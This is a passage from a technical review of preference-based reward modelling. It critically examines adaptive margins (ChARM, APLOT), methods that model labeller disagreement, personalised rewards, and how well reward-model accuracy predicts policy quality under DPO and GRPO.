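| Both, plus self-training | 74.4% | 64.4% | 73.8% | 62.6% |

Averaged over seen and unseen characters, the margin and fine-tuning term together raised agreement from 56.5% to 68.6% for consistency and from 55.1% to 66.4% for attractiveness. Without the fine-tuning term, agreement was 65.0% for consistency and 61.5% for attractiveness. The margin accounted for nearly all of the gain on unseen characters, while the fine-tuning term helped mainly on seen ones.

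Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.2%, so each was probably measured on 500 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about four points either way. Gains of ten points are therefore real for this test set, but gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

The Bradley-Terry model did no better than chance on unseen characters. Almost any useful signal would improve on that, so these gains are a poor guide to what the margin would add to a competent reward model. The same language model did much better on general tasks. Fang and colleagues trained it on Skywork's public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and tested it on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

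| Margin | RewardBench | Of which Chat-Hard | Of which Reasoning | JudgeBench | Of which maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 83.1% | 88.0% | 66.8% | 85.7% |
| From GPT-4o | 88.2% | 84.7% | 87.4% | 66.2% | 78.6% |
| Act-adaptive | 90.5% | 86.2% | 94.8% | 68.1% | 75.0% |

The gains here were about three points and one point. More than half of the RewardBench gain came from reasoning, where most pairs have a correct answer, so it is weak evidence about subjective ambiguity. The maths score on JudgeBench fell by more than ten points.

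The later version of the paper, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also reports smaller gains. It presents two versions of the margin and reports improvements over Bradley-Terry of 2.95% on general tasks and 4.85% on role-play, whereas *ChARM* reported 13% on role-play with self-training included. A stronger baseline would explain most of the difference, because there is less to gain once the ordinary model is well above chance. Different labels may also have contributed. *ChARM* describes its training pairs as labelled by experts, but the later paper's accompanying form, *Responsible NLP Checklist* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports that annotators were recruited through crowdsourcing. The later figures are the better forecast for a developer who already has a reasonable reward model.

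Even these gains may come partly from the fine-tuning term rather than the margin. *ChARM* tests the margin without the term, but not the reverse. A comparison quoted by Li and colleagues does test a similar term without a margin, by adding it to an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On a 2-billion-parameter model, the term raised accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on test pairs from the training source and from 64.5% to 66.8% on RewardBench.

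### How APLOT sets larger margins for hard pairs

Li and colleagues follow the difficulty rule. They aim to assign the largest margins to pairs whose responses are similar in meaning and whose predicted reward gap is small, so that the model learns finer distinctions and stops optimizing on easy pairs.

Their method, APLOT, first compares every preferred response in a training batch with every rejected response in it, including responses to other prompts. Each comparison gets a cost:

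cost = γ × similarity + (1 − γ) × (1 − σ(reward difference))

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of the two texts, where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. With γ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, two responses with similarity 0.9 and equal rewards have a cost of 0.70, and a pair with similarity 0.7 and a reward gap of 2 has a cost of 0.41.

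If each pair's own cost were used as its margin, a 60–40 near-tie with a similarity of 0.9 would settle at a gap of about 0.54 instead of 0.41. The distortion is mild because the cost can't exceed 1, but it is in the wrong direction.

APLOT passes all the costs to optimal transport, a method for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost, instead of using the pair's own cost directly. Each preferred response has an equal weight, which the method divides among the rejected responses. The pair's margin is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by its cost. A small entropy term spreads the matches out slightly.

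Favoring matches between dissimilar responses works against the stated aim. A response is usually most similar to the other response to its own prompt, so the method will tend to match it with a response to a different prompt. For example, suppose a batch has two pairs, with a similarity of 0.2 between responses to different prompts.

| Pair | Preferred response's reward | Rejected response's reward | Pair's own cost | Margin |
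|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Clear winner | 2.0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

The near-tie has the higher cost but gets the smaller margin, because APLOT matches each preferred response mostly with the other pair's rejected response. If both rewards in the near-tie were 0.5 instead of 1.5, its margin would be 0.15 and the clear pair's would be 0.10. The near-tie is equally hard either way, because its reward gap is still 0. APLOT's margin therefore depends heavily on comparisons between different prompts, which the labels don't train the model to make correctly.

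The size of the margin is also odd. In a batch of B pairs, the weights for one preferred response add up to 1/B, so no margin can exceed 1/B. With the listed batch size of 128, the limit is 0.008, and a margin that small would change the push by at most 0.002. A simpler variant, PointMargin, adds up the costs without weights. If the average cost were 0.3, its margins would be around 38, and the push would be almost 1 on every pair, easy or hard. Li and colleagues report that both variants learn faster and end up more accurate than the ordinary loss, although their margins, computed from the formulas as written, differ by a factor of about 16,000. Their code may rescale the weights. If it doesn't, differences in difficulty between pairs can hardly explain either result.

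### APLOT's accuracy

The main comparison used Google's small Gemma 2B model and 40,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback data set. HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench column uses expert judgements of chatbot answers.

| Method | Unified Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
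| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% | 61.1% |
| Bradley-Terry with a fine-tuning term | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with a DPO term | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| APLOT | 73.8% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% |

APLOT leads on all four tests, but Li and colleagues took the other results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods, so differences in training may explain some of its lead. Its RewardBench score also appears slightly high, since the four category scores average 73.2%.

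Most of the RewardBench gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 80.8%. On Chat-Hard, where the responses are close in quality and a difficulty rule should help most, accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 42.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

The advantage nearly disappears with a larger model. An APLOT model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.1% on RewardBench, against 91.8% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Applying APLOT to Skywork's existing reward model raised its score from 92.5% to a reported 94.4%, though the category scores again average less, at 93.4%. On RM-Bench, the same step raised accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1%, with gains of about three points in chat and maths and none in code. Further training with the ordinary loss might also have improved the Skywork model, but the paper doesn't report a result for this.

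Li and colleagues also trained APLOT on 20,000 pairs with 20% label noise. It averaged 76.2% across three test sets, compared with 72.4% for Bradley-Terry and 74.0% for a fixed margin. APLOT did better even though label noise should be a problem for a difficulty rule, because a pair the model ranks correctly looks hard when its label is wrong.

APLOT's average lead over Bradley-Terry under label noise is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. Most of the lead came from HHH Alignment, where APLOT was ahead by nearly nine points. The reported accuracies there all fit a test of 192 pairs, so that lead amounts to 17 pairs. On Unified Feedback, APLOT led by only 0.3 points. Small margins barely increase the influence of a wrong label on a pair with a strongly negative reward gap, so they can do little damage there. The noise was also random, so the test does not show how APLOT handles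 pairs that people disagree about.

The two methods set opposite margins for a near-tie, yet both papers report higher benchmark accuracy and better policies than with Bradley-Terry. The direction of the margin may therefore affect these benchmark results less than the methods' other changes do. No experiment has reversed the direction while keeping everything else fixed.

### Whether the model confirms its own errors

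One objection to self-set margins is that they reinforce the model's mistakes, though this applies mostly to confidence rules. Suppose the label on a pair is correct, but the reward gap is −1 and the language model favours the rejected response by 3. The ordinary loss would push the gap up with a strength of 0.73. With the act-adaptive margin of −3, the push falls to 0.12, so the model learns about a sixth as much from a label that would correct its error.

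In the ablations, such cases did not outweigh the benefits on average. Adding the margin without the fine-tuning term improved agreement with people on both criteria, for seen and unseen characters. Accuracy should have fallen if the language model had been wrong more often than the reward model. Margins from GPT-4o, which do not depend on the trained model's own errors, also did worse than act-adaptive margins on both general benchmarks. That comparison is limited evidence, since a badly scaled margin can fail even if the judge ranks every pair well.

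Average accuracy can hide losses on the pairs that the language model gets wrong, and the ten-point fall in JudgeBench maths is a reason to check for them. In maths, a fluent wrong solution can be more probable than an awkward correct one, and a margin based on probability would then favour the wrong solution. *ChARM* does not investigate this fall. A direct test would split the held-out pairs by whether the language model favours the human choice, then compare the new model with Bradley-Terry on each group. Self-confirmation would appear as lower accuracy than Bradley-Terry on the pairs where the language model does not favour the human choice, even if overall accuracy had risen.

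Self-training relies more on the model's own judgement. Fang and colleagues used the trained reward model to score unlabelled pairs. Each pair's score was the model's reward gap plus the act-adaptive margin. They added high-scoring pairs to the training data and kept middling pairs for the next round. They also added low-scoring pairs, but first made the rejected response worse. To do this, they had a strong language model rewrite it badly, replaced it with a reply in another character's voice, or deleted its actions and expressions, such as "stomps angrily" in the Doraemon example.

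The table shows the average agreement with human labels on unseen characters, starting from two amounts of human-labelled data.

| Round of self-training | Starting from 2,250 pairs | Starting from 4,800 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 62.2% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 61.3% |

With the smaller starting set, accuracy was still rising after four rounds, when self-training had roughly doubled the data. The result was about as good as starting with 4,800 human-labelled pairs. With the larger set, accuracy peaked after two rounds and then fell back to its starting level. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to noisy pairs. This is consistent with the objection that the model selects pairs that match its existing judgement, including its errors, and then trains on them as if people had labelled them.

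With about 500 test pairs per criterion, the rise and fall are both small enough to be partly due to chance. The final *ChARM* scores are also too high, because they come from the best round for each criterion, the first for consistency and the second for attractiveness. The researchers seem to have chosen when to stop by looking at the test results. Running all four rounds would have produced no gain on average.

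Self-training does not show that the model can resolve ambiguous pairs either. It adds pairs the model is already confident about and makes doubtful pairs easy by degrading one response. The degraded responses may also teach a shortcut. If deleting stage directions always makes a response the loser, a reward model can learn to favour stage directions whether or not they suit the character.

A developer considering either kind of margin can first check it on a sample of pairs that several people have labelled, comparing the calculated margin for each pair with how evenly the labellers split. A useful margin should be close to zero on pairs that divide people and grow as agreement rises. If it is just as large on the divided pairs as on the others, the ordinary loss is the better choice.

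## Modelling disagreement instead of setting a margin

When people split evenly between two responses, the best reward gap is 0, whether the pair is a near-tie or a diverging pair. A fixed target margin doesn't change this. A margin that depends on which response the label favours can move the gap away from 0, but the reward model then ranks one response above the other, which is wrong for both kinds of pair. The model has to output more than one number per response to distinguish near-ties from diverging pairs.

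### A mean and a spread for each response

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the conflicting labels in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, trained a reward model that gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together these describe a normal distribution, or bell curve, of the scores that different people would give the response. When people compare responses A and B, the difference between the two scores is also normal:

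mean of the difference = μA − μB

variance of the difference = σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation ρ is high when the people who like A also tend to like B, as they would with two versions of the same poem. Zhang and colleagues estimate ρ as the share of labellers who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant η between 0 and 1.

Fixed cut-offs turn the difference into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference for A, and anything larger means a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs with minus signs apply to B. The area under the curve in each interval is the predicted share of labellers who would give that label. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted shares and the real ones, which are calculated from every label on the pair. The real shares work like a soft label with five possible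 outcomes instead of two.

The table applies this to two invented pairs with four labels each, using η = 1 and plausible values of σ.

| | Near-tie | Diverging pair |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two ties, one slight preference each way | Two significant preferences each way |
| Difference between the means | 0 | 0 |
| σ of each response | 0.7 | 2 |
| ρ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.7 | 2.8 |
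| Predicted ties | 52% | 14% |
| Predicted slight preferences | 22% each way | 13% each way |
| Predicted significant preferences | 2% each way | 30% each way |

A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a gap of 0. Here the means are also equal, but the spreads are very different. The fit to the diverging pair is still poor, because a bell curve centred on zero peaks where there are no labellers. A larger σ would improve the fit, but no value of σ would give the curve two peaks.

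The ties and strength ratings are essential to this method. When the means are equal, the model predicts that half of people will prefer A whatever the spread, so labels that record only a winner can't show whether σ should be 0.7 or 2. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier mean-and-variance method by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and strength and treats the two scores as independent, did much worse than their model.

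### How well these models find diverging pairs

To look for diverging pairs, Zhang and colleagues compute |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB) and treat low values as a sign of disagreement. They chose the constant λ using 500 development pairs. With λ = 1, the near-tie above scores −1.4 and the diverging pair −4.

They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict what share of labellers would give a response each rating from 1 to 5. Unlike a bell curve, the predicted distribution can have a peak at each end. The product of the predicted shares of 1s and 5s measures how divisive a response is. If a fifth of labellers would give a response 1 and a fifth would give it 5, the product is 0.04. If all of them would give it 3, the product is 0, although the average rating may be 3 in both cases.

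The table compares the models on 500 held-out pairs from each data set. Accuracy is the share of individual labels that a model's predictions match, so disagreement between labellers keeps it well below 100%. AUROC, as before, is the chance that the method ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
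|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all labels | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Classifier over ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Modelling the spread did not reduce accuracy, and it raised detection from slightly below chance to above it, but detection was still weak. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 pairs diverge, and that the detection scores for diverging and agreed pairs follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.615, a threshold that flags 85 of the 850 agreed pairs would catch only about 29 of the diverging ones and miss the other 121. Three-quarters of the flagged pairs would be ones that people agree on. At an AUROC of 0.648, the same threshold would catch about 34 diverging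 pairs. Only about 11% of MultiPref's pairs are sharply conflicting, so a test of 500 pairs gives a rough estimate, and the 0.615 could easily be off by 0.08 in either direction.

One weakness is that the detection formula leaves out the correlation ρ, because a new pair has no labels to estimate it from. During training, the model can learn from ties that two versions of a divisive poem appeal to the same people, so it can correctly predict a tie while keeping a large σ for both. If the two versions were a new pair, the formula would flag them as diverging. The classifier has the same problem because it also judges each response separately.

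A weak detector may still help find the most divisive prompts for people to read. Zhang and colleagues ran their classifier on responses from five leading models to each WildBench prompt and averaged the results. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved disputes over whether to comply or refuse, and another eight were underspecified. They did not report how many disputes over compliance a random 50 prompts would contain. In the HelpSteer2 sample, only 4% of conflicting pairs paired an answer with a refusal, so the classifier may be much better at spotting refusals than at spotting the far more common disagreements about length or style.

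### Ordinal rewards

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* obtains a distribution over scores without adding parts to the language model. Given a prompt and a response, the method takes the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token and rescales them to add up to 1. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training raises this probability for the preferred response, and the reward is the mean of a response's distribution.

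The paper presents the method as a way to capture disagreement, since a distribution over nine scores can have two peaks. But the model can't learn from preference labels alone when two peaks are appropriate. On a pair that splits people evenly, a tied draw counts against both labels, so the loss is lowest when the two scores never tie. For example, A could score 1 or 9 with equal probability while B always scores 5. If both always scored 5, the loss would be infinite. Training therefore pushes the model towards the same polarised distributions for a near-tie as for a diverging pair with the same labels.

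The good, normal and bad labels described earlier do not test the method on diverging pairs either. In the paper, disagreement means that two labellers both prefer A but differ on whether B is normal or bad. The paper treats a pair as an error and removes it if the preferred response has the lower quality label.

The role-play experiment compared the ordinal model with a Bradley-Terry baseline. The baseline is labelled "with margin", but it uses INF-ORM's weights of 1, 3 and 10, chosen by how far apart the two quality labels are. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B. The test had 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The overall score averages pairwise accuracy and three measures of whether the model ranks good responses first and bad ones last.

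| Method | Accuracy, role-play data | Overall, role-play data | Accuracy, mixed data | Overall, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 63.5% | 73.8% | 66.3% |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry | 71.0% | 64.2% | 75.3% | 67.9% |
| Ordinal | 71.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% | 68.1% |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 72.1% | 65.4% | 75.8% | 70.2% |

The fair comparison is between the ordinal model and the weighted baseline, since both use quality labels. The ordinal model leads by 1.1 and 0.5 points on pairwise accuracy, and by 1.2 and 2.3 points overall. With mixed data, the full method was 2.0 points more accurate than ordinary Bradley-Terry, and the weights alone gave 1.5 of those points. The ordinal approach looks slightly better, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it handles disagreement better.

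The quality labels also cut a 32-billion-parameter model's calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. That test compared the model's confidence with one verified quality label per response, so it did not measure whether a predicted 60% matches a 60–40 split among people.

### Rankings in RoleRM

Ding and colleagues trained RoleRM, a reward model for role-play, on what they call continuous implicit preferences. The training targets are ordinary preference labels, not values between 0 and 1 as the name suggests. Trained annotators ranked five responses from best to worst, and the researchers converted each ranking into pairs and used the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

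Ding and colleagues tried three ways to form the pairs. Comparing only neighbours in the ranking gives four pairs, comparing the best and worst with everything else gives seven, and using every combination gives ten. Training on neighbours alone did not converge reliably. They attribute this to weak gradients, but noisy labels probably contributed too, because neighbours are the most likely to be nearly tied.

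RoleRM removes disagreement from its data instead of modelling it. Filtering out uncertain pairs with majority votes and a second check improved results. They improved again after several experts together re-judged the best and worst responses in the uncertain groups and discarded those they couldn't settle.

Ding and colleagues then retrained RoleRM from scratch on their own data mixed with public data. It scored 88.3% on their own benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the best public reward model they tested. However, the benchmark leaves out most doubtful pairs. Annotators kept a pair only if the preferred response was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other, and only 172 of one pool of 1,000 pairs passed all the filters. The result supports careful labelling for role-play pairs with a clear winner, but provides no evidence about pairs on which people disagree. Ding and colleagues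 also did not use RoleRM to train a policy.

### Rewards that depend on the person

A large spread indicates that people disagree, but not which response a particular person would want. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, make the reward depend on the person as well as the response:

reward for person h = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The features φ describe the response and are the same for everyone, while each person h has their own weights w. The developer learns the features from labels by many people, each tagged with an anonymous ID. For a new user, the developer freezes the features, asks the user to compare a few pairs of responses, and learns only that user's weights, which is a simple classification problem.

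In the earlier example of the user panicking about a presentation, suppose the model has learned two features, warmth and directness. The brisk reply has a warmth of 1 and a directness of 3, and the warm reply has a warmth of 3 and a directness of 1. These values are invented, and real learned features have no names.

| | Person who values directness | Person who values warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on warmth | 0.2 | 1.2 |
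| Weight on directness | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reward for the brisk reply | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Reward for the warm reply | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Chance of choosing the brisk reply | 88% | 12% |

If the two kinds of people are equally common, a Bradley-Terry model again settles at a gap of 0. The personal model gives a gap of 2 for one kind and −2 for the other. In a near-tie, the two replies have nearly the same features, so the gap is close to 0 for both kinds of people.

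Barreto and colleagues describe the benefit of personalisation as a game in which a player picks a response and wins if the user prefers it. On this pair, a player who chooses before learning who the user is will win half the time, while one who chooses afterwards will win 88% of the time. Personalisation therefore helps on diverging pairs like this one, but not on near-ties where each person would choose either response half the time.

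They also prove a bound on how far the loss measured in training can be from the loss across all users. If v_within is the average variance of the loss on one person's labels and v_between is the variance of the average loss across people, the main term of the bound is proportional to:

√((v_within / n + v_between) / m)

m is the number of people and n is the number of labels from each. Collecting more labels from the same people reduces only the first part. If the two variances are equal, getting 10,000 labels from 1,000 people instead of 100 makes this term about three times smaller. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is lowest when each person gives only one, but a developer also needs enough labels per person to estimate their weights.

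In experiments with language models, Barreto and colleagues found that the advantage over an ordinary reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much their preferences differed. If everyone in the data gives directness the same weight, the model may never learn it as a separate feature. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) therefore treats a sufficiently diverse set of users as a condition for learning what each one wants.

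Fitting a separate reward model for each user would take far more labels than any one person provides, so most methods share components between people, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. LoRe, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses, learns several reward functions and gives each person a weighted average of them. The weights can't be negative, so LoRe can represent disagreement over a pair only if at least two of its reward functions rank the responses in opposite orders. PAL, which *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes, builds an "ideal point" for each user from shared prototypes and gives higher rewards to responses closer to it.

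Another option is to train one reward model per group of similar people. This needs less data from each person, but *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that people's preferences shift, that it may be unclear which group someone belongs to, and that broad groups can hide disagreement while narrow ones have too little data.

Personal weights also do not resolve every diverging pair. Labellers who disagreed about the request to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server were probably interpreting it differently, and the same user might want a description one day and a command prompt the next. People also choose inconsistently. If a new user picks the response they lean towards 80% of the time, about two of their first ten comparisons will record the opposite preference.

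### What these models cost

The mean-and-variance model needs several labels on the same pair. At four labels per pair, a budget of 10,000 labels covers 2,500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is cheaper than collecting several labels on every pair, because the trained model can then flag disagreement on the rest. But the model's AUROC is near 0.6, so its predictions are a poor substitute for more labels.

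A personal model needs several labels from the same person, but they can be on different pairs. A developer with only one label per pair can therefore still train a personal model if the data records who gave each label. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is not enough to test the model, because it compares every prediction with a single shared answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) therefore includes each user's history and preferences in the test.

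Modelling disagreement also requires more calibration. Zhang and colleagues had to choose η, λ and the cut-offs, and they added a small constant to every σ and every predicted label probability to keep training stable. Training need not take longer, since the ordinal model took 6.9 hours and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size took 7.3.

### How a policy could use the distribution

The mean-and-variance model ranks pairs about as accurately as Bradley-Terry, so there is little reason to expect a better policy from it if the developer trains the policy on the mean alone and ignores the spread, σ.

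One way to use the modelled disagreement is to reward a cautious estimate, such as the score that 90% of people would exceed. For a normal distribution, this is μ − 1.28σ. A divisive reply with a mean of 2 and a σ of 2 would get −0.56, while a bland reply with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5 would get 0.36. The policy would learn to write the bland reply, even though the divisive one has the higher mean. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a similar penalty on uncertainty as future work. Such a penalty could make the policy dull without reliably making it safer, because refusals divide people too.

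When a request is underspecified, the policy could instead ask the user what they want, but AI judges will probably give this lower scores. On a set of underspecified prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses covering several interpretations and 6.94 to responses asking for clarification.

With a personal reward model, a developer can tailor responses to each user's preferences. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists several ways to do this, from training a separate policy for each user to adjusting a few user-specific parameters. The simplest is to sample several responses from one shared policy and return the one that the user's reward model scores highest.

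None of this shows that modelling disagreement improves a policy. Zhang and colleagues leave training a policy on distributional rewards to future work.

### When a single score is enough

If a product must give everyone the same answer and its developer wants to please as many people as possible, only the share of people who prefer each response matters. For a 60–40 pair, the more popular response is the right choice however much people care. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates that share directly. Barreto and colleagues also show that when people agree, a model that can distinguish between individuals offers no benefit and may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

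Some behaviour should also be the same whatever individual users prefer. A developer who has decided which dangerous requests to refuse doesn't want a reward model that learns to comply for users who dislike refusals. A single score trained on labels that follow the developer's written rule is simpler to check and harder to undermine.

Individual labels can still matter when the developer writes the rule. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a policy that refuses whenever any user believes it should. That rule depends on the most cautious person's label, which a majority vote would discard. Once the developer has used the individual labels to decide which response is correct, the reward model can learn the decision as a single score.

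## Testing whether a margin improves the policy

Developers build reward models to train policies, but most of the evidence for margins comes from reward models' pairwise accuracy. Meta, for example, tested the margin in Llama 2 only on reward models and dropped it for Llama 3. A few studies also train policies, but their results depend heavily on how long training ran, how strongly a penalty limited changes to the policy, and who judged the responses.

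### Why an accurate reward model can train a poor policy

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on that distance. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is very slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, however well it ranks those responses. They call the variance of the scores across the policy's responses reward variance. A less accurate reward model with higher reward variance can train a better policy in the same number of steps.

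A small example shows why. Suppose a policy chooses among a few fixed responses by giving each an adjustable number and turning those numbers into probabilities. A training step changes the number for response y in proportion to:

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. If every reward is close to the average, the policy barely moves.

Suppose the policy starts by writing responses A, B and C equally often, and their true qualities are 0, 3 and 4, so the average quality starts at 2.33. The table gives the average quality of the best policy under each of three reward models, with a penalty of strength β = 0.1 for drifting from the starting policy.

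| Rewards for A, B and C | Pairwise accuracy | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.01, 0.02 | 100% | 2.47 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 67% | 3.00 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 100% | 4.00 |

The first model makes no ranking errors, but the policy's quality initially improves 75 times more slowly with it than with the second, and the penalty then stops the policy close to where it began. The third model is the first with its rewards multiplied by 100. A margin that widens reward gaps could therefore improve a policy in the same way as multiplying the rewards by a constant, without teaching the reward model anything.

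Razin and colleagues also show that the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so a benchmark that leaves out the policy cannot fully predict the result. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), who built RewardBench 2, reach a similar conclusion from experiments. They find its scores useful for best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, they advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model, because using the top-scoring model itself may not work.

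### A margin can act like a weaker penalty

The penalty makes the size of a gap matter even after training. For the earlier 60–40 pair, the correct gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A by about 58 when β is 0.1. A target margin of 1 raises the gap to 0.73 and the multiplier to about 1,500. The developer could get the same odds from the ordinary reward model by lowering β to 0.055.

The table gives the β that would have the same effect as a margin of 1 on other pairs.

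| Share of labels for A | Gap, no margin | Gap, margin of 1 | Equivalent β without a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.055 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 0.062 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 0.071 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 0.082 |

A fixed margin thus roughly amounts to reducing the penalty, and the reduction is largest on the pairs where people agree least. If a policy trained with a margin beats one trained without it at the same β, the penalty may simply have been too strong for the policy trained without it.

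The same problem is more direct in DPO, where the reward gap is β times the change in the policy's log-odds. With β at 0.1, a target margin of 1 requires those log-odds to shift by an extra 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Training stops well before the policy shifts that much, but the margin still moves it further from its starting point.

Some uses of a reward model avoid the problem. Best-of-n sampling picks the same response if every reward triples. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, usually takes the rewards for a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts their average from each and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 therefore become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do rewards of 3, 6 and 9.

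GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If all the responses in a group are nearly tied, as they can be for ambiguous pairs, the division turns tiny differences into full-sized ones. This removes most of the benefit of keeping reward gaps small on near-ties, unless the algorithm skips the division. Margins can still affect GRPO by changing the order of the responses or their relative spacing.

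### Accuracy and win rates under preference-over-preference training

Chittepu and colleagues ran the most thorough policy test of an adaptive margin, using the DPO version of their method. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on example answers from UltraFeedback, then trained it on about 60,000 preference pairs from the same source. The score difference between the two responses in each pair served as its known margin. They also used these differences to determine which of two preferences was stronger, and their method then discarded the scores.

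They compared policies on three measures: the accuracy of each policy's implicit rewards on held-out UltraFeedback pairs; its win rate against ordinary DPO, judged by the larger reward model UltraRM; and its length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score. The ranges are confidence intervals over six training runs.

| DPO training | Accuracy | Win rate against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2% ± 0.2 | – | 11.7% ± 0.7 |
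| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% ± 0.3 | 54.9% ± 0.3 | 11.7% ± 1.0 |
| Known margins | 71.9% ± 0.3 | 61.3% ± 1.2 | 12.4% ± 0.7 |
| Known margins used as weights | 72.1% ± 0.2 | 53.7% ± 0.6 | 11.0% ± 0.8 |
| Compared preferences, iterative sampling | 80.0% ± 0.4 | 57.8% ± 0.9 | 12.3% ± 0.7 |
| Compared preferences, random sampling | 71.1% ± 0.2 | 62.4% ± 1.1 | 14.2% ± 1.1 |

Iterative sampling was eight points more accurate than known margins, but its policy won less often. Random sampling had the lowest accuracy and the highest win rate. Across the six methods, counting ordinary DPO's win rate as 50%, the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.14. The overall RewardBench score tracked win rate much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.83. However, six policies from one study can't establish a general rule.

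Chittepu and colleagues explain the mismatch by looking at which pairs each policy ranks correctly. The policy trained with iterative sampling correctly ranks more of the pairs with small score differences and fewer of those with large ones. Accuracy weights both kinds of pair equally, but ranking near-ties correctly does little to improve a policy.

The extra skill on close pairs may also be specific to UltraFeedback. Iterative sampling lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Chat-Hard pairs, whose responses are close in quality, from 64.5% to 59.6%. It also lowered reasoning accuracy from 75.9% to 69.8%, but raised accuracy on ordinary chat from 75.7% to 87.7%. If the policy had learned to judge quality more finely, it should not have become worse on Chat-Hard, so it probably learned something about how UltraFeedback's scores were assigned.

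The win rates warrant some caution for the same reason. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, so the judge and the known margins are based on the same set of scores. UltraRM agreed with GPT-4.1-mini, another possible judge, on 69% of 512 prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the clear advantage of known margins over ordinary DPO shrinks to 0.7 points, which is within the intervals, and iterative sampling is level with known margins. Only random sampling differs clearly from the rest under both judges.

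Results with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, were similar, though they were reported without intervals. Iterative sampling reached 82% accuracy and a 56% win rate, compared with 70% and 59% for known margins and 71% and 63% for random sampling. But on AlpacaEval 2, iterative sampling scored higher than known margins, 12.9% to 11.2%, so which of the two trains the better policy depends on the judge.

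### When a language model compares the preferences

In the more realistic test, where GPT-4.1-mini judged which preference was stronger, Chittepu and colleagues trained every method on the same 5,000 preference pairs and tested only random sampling.

| DPO training | Accuracy | Win rate against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
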